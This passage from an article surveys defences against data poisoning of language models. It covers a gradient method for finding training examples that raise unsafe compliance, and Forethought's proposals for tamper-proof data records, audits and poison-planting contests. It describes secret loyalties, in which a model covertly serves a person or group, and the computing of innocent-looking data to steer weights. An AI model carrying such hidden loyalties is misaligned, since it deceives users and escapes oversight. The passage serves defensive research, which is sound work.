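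| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The headline 22% reduction is relative and refers to Qwen, where the rate fell by almost 11 percentage points. General ability mostly stayed about the same. All the gradients came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the scores carried over to other models to a useful degree.

The comparison with the gradient method is somewhat unfair to the judge, because nobody had poisoned Tulu 3 and the judge had to discard a fifth of a dataset that probably contained little openly unsafe text. But it shows that an example's effect on safety can be nearly independent of its content. The gradient method tended to remove arithmetic word problems, simple programming tasks, and solutions to mathematics problems that contained error messages from failed code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may reinforce a habit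 of complying immediately, though they stress that they haven't established this.

The method also requires the developer to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. A collection of unsafe answers would be of little help in finding data that make a model fond of Catholicism, and Reddy and colleagues did not test the method on such hidden preferences.

### Recording where the data came from

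*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, relies more on controlling who can add to the data than on reading it. Forethought is mainly concerned with secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a person or group. It expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

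Under Forethought's preferred plan, companies would keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and audit each model after training. The record would let a company filter the data before training and re-examine it if an audit found something suspicious. A second plan omits the record, and Forethought doubts that it would be enough in the long run. Forethought suspects that leading companies currently do no more than audit the trained models.

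Forethought proposes contests in which one team plants poison and another tries to detect it, with each side improving its methods in turn. It would put about 55% of additional research effort into defences that work without a data record, because companies may not have one in time, and about 40% into defences with one. Drawing on subliminal learning, it also asks whether an attacker with access to a half-trained model could compute innocent-looking data that push the model's weights in a chosen direction. Forethought suggests rejecting data created during training unless the company can verify their origin.

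Records of origin suit data that a company produces or buys, including fine-tuning sets like those in *Phantom Transfer*. They help less with pretraining text from the open web. Even a perfect record could show only that a comment praising Boeing came from a particular travel blog on a particular day, not who wrote it or why.
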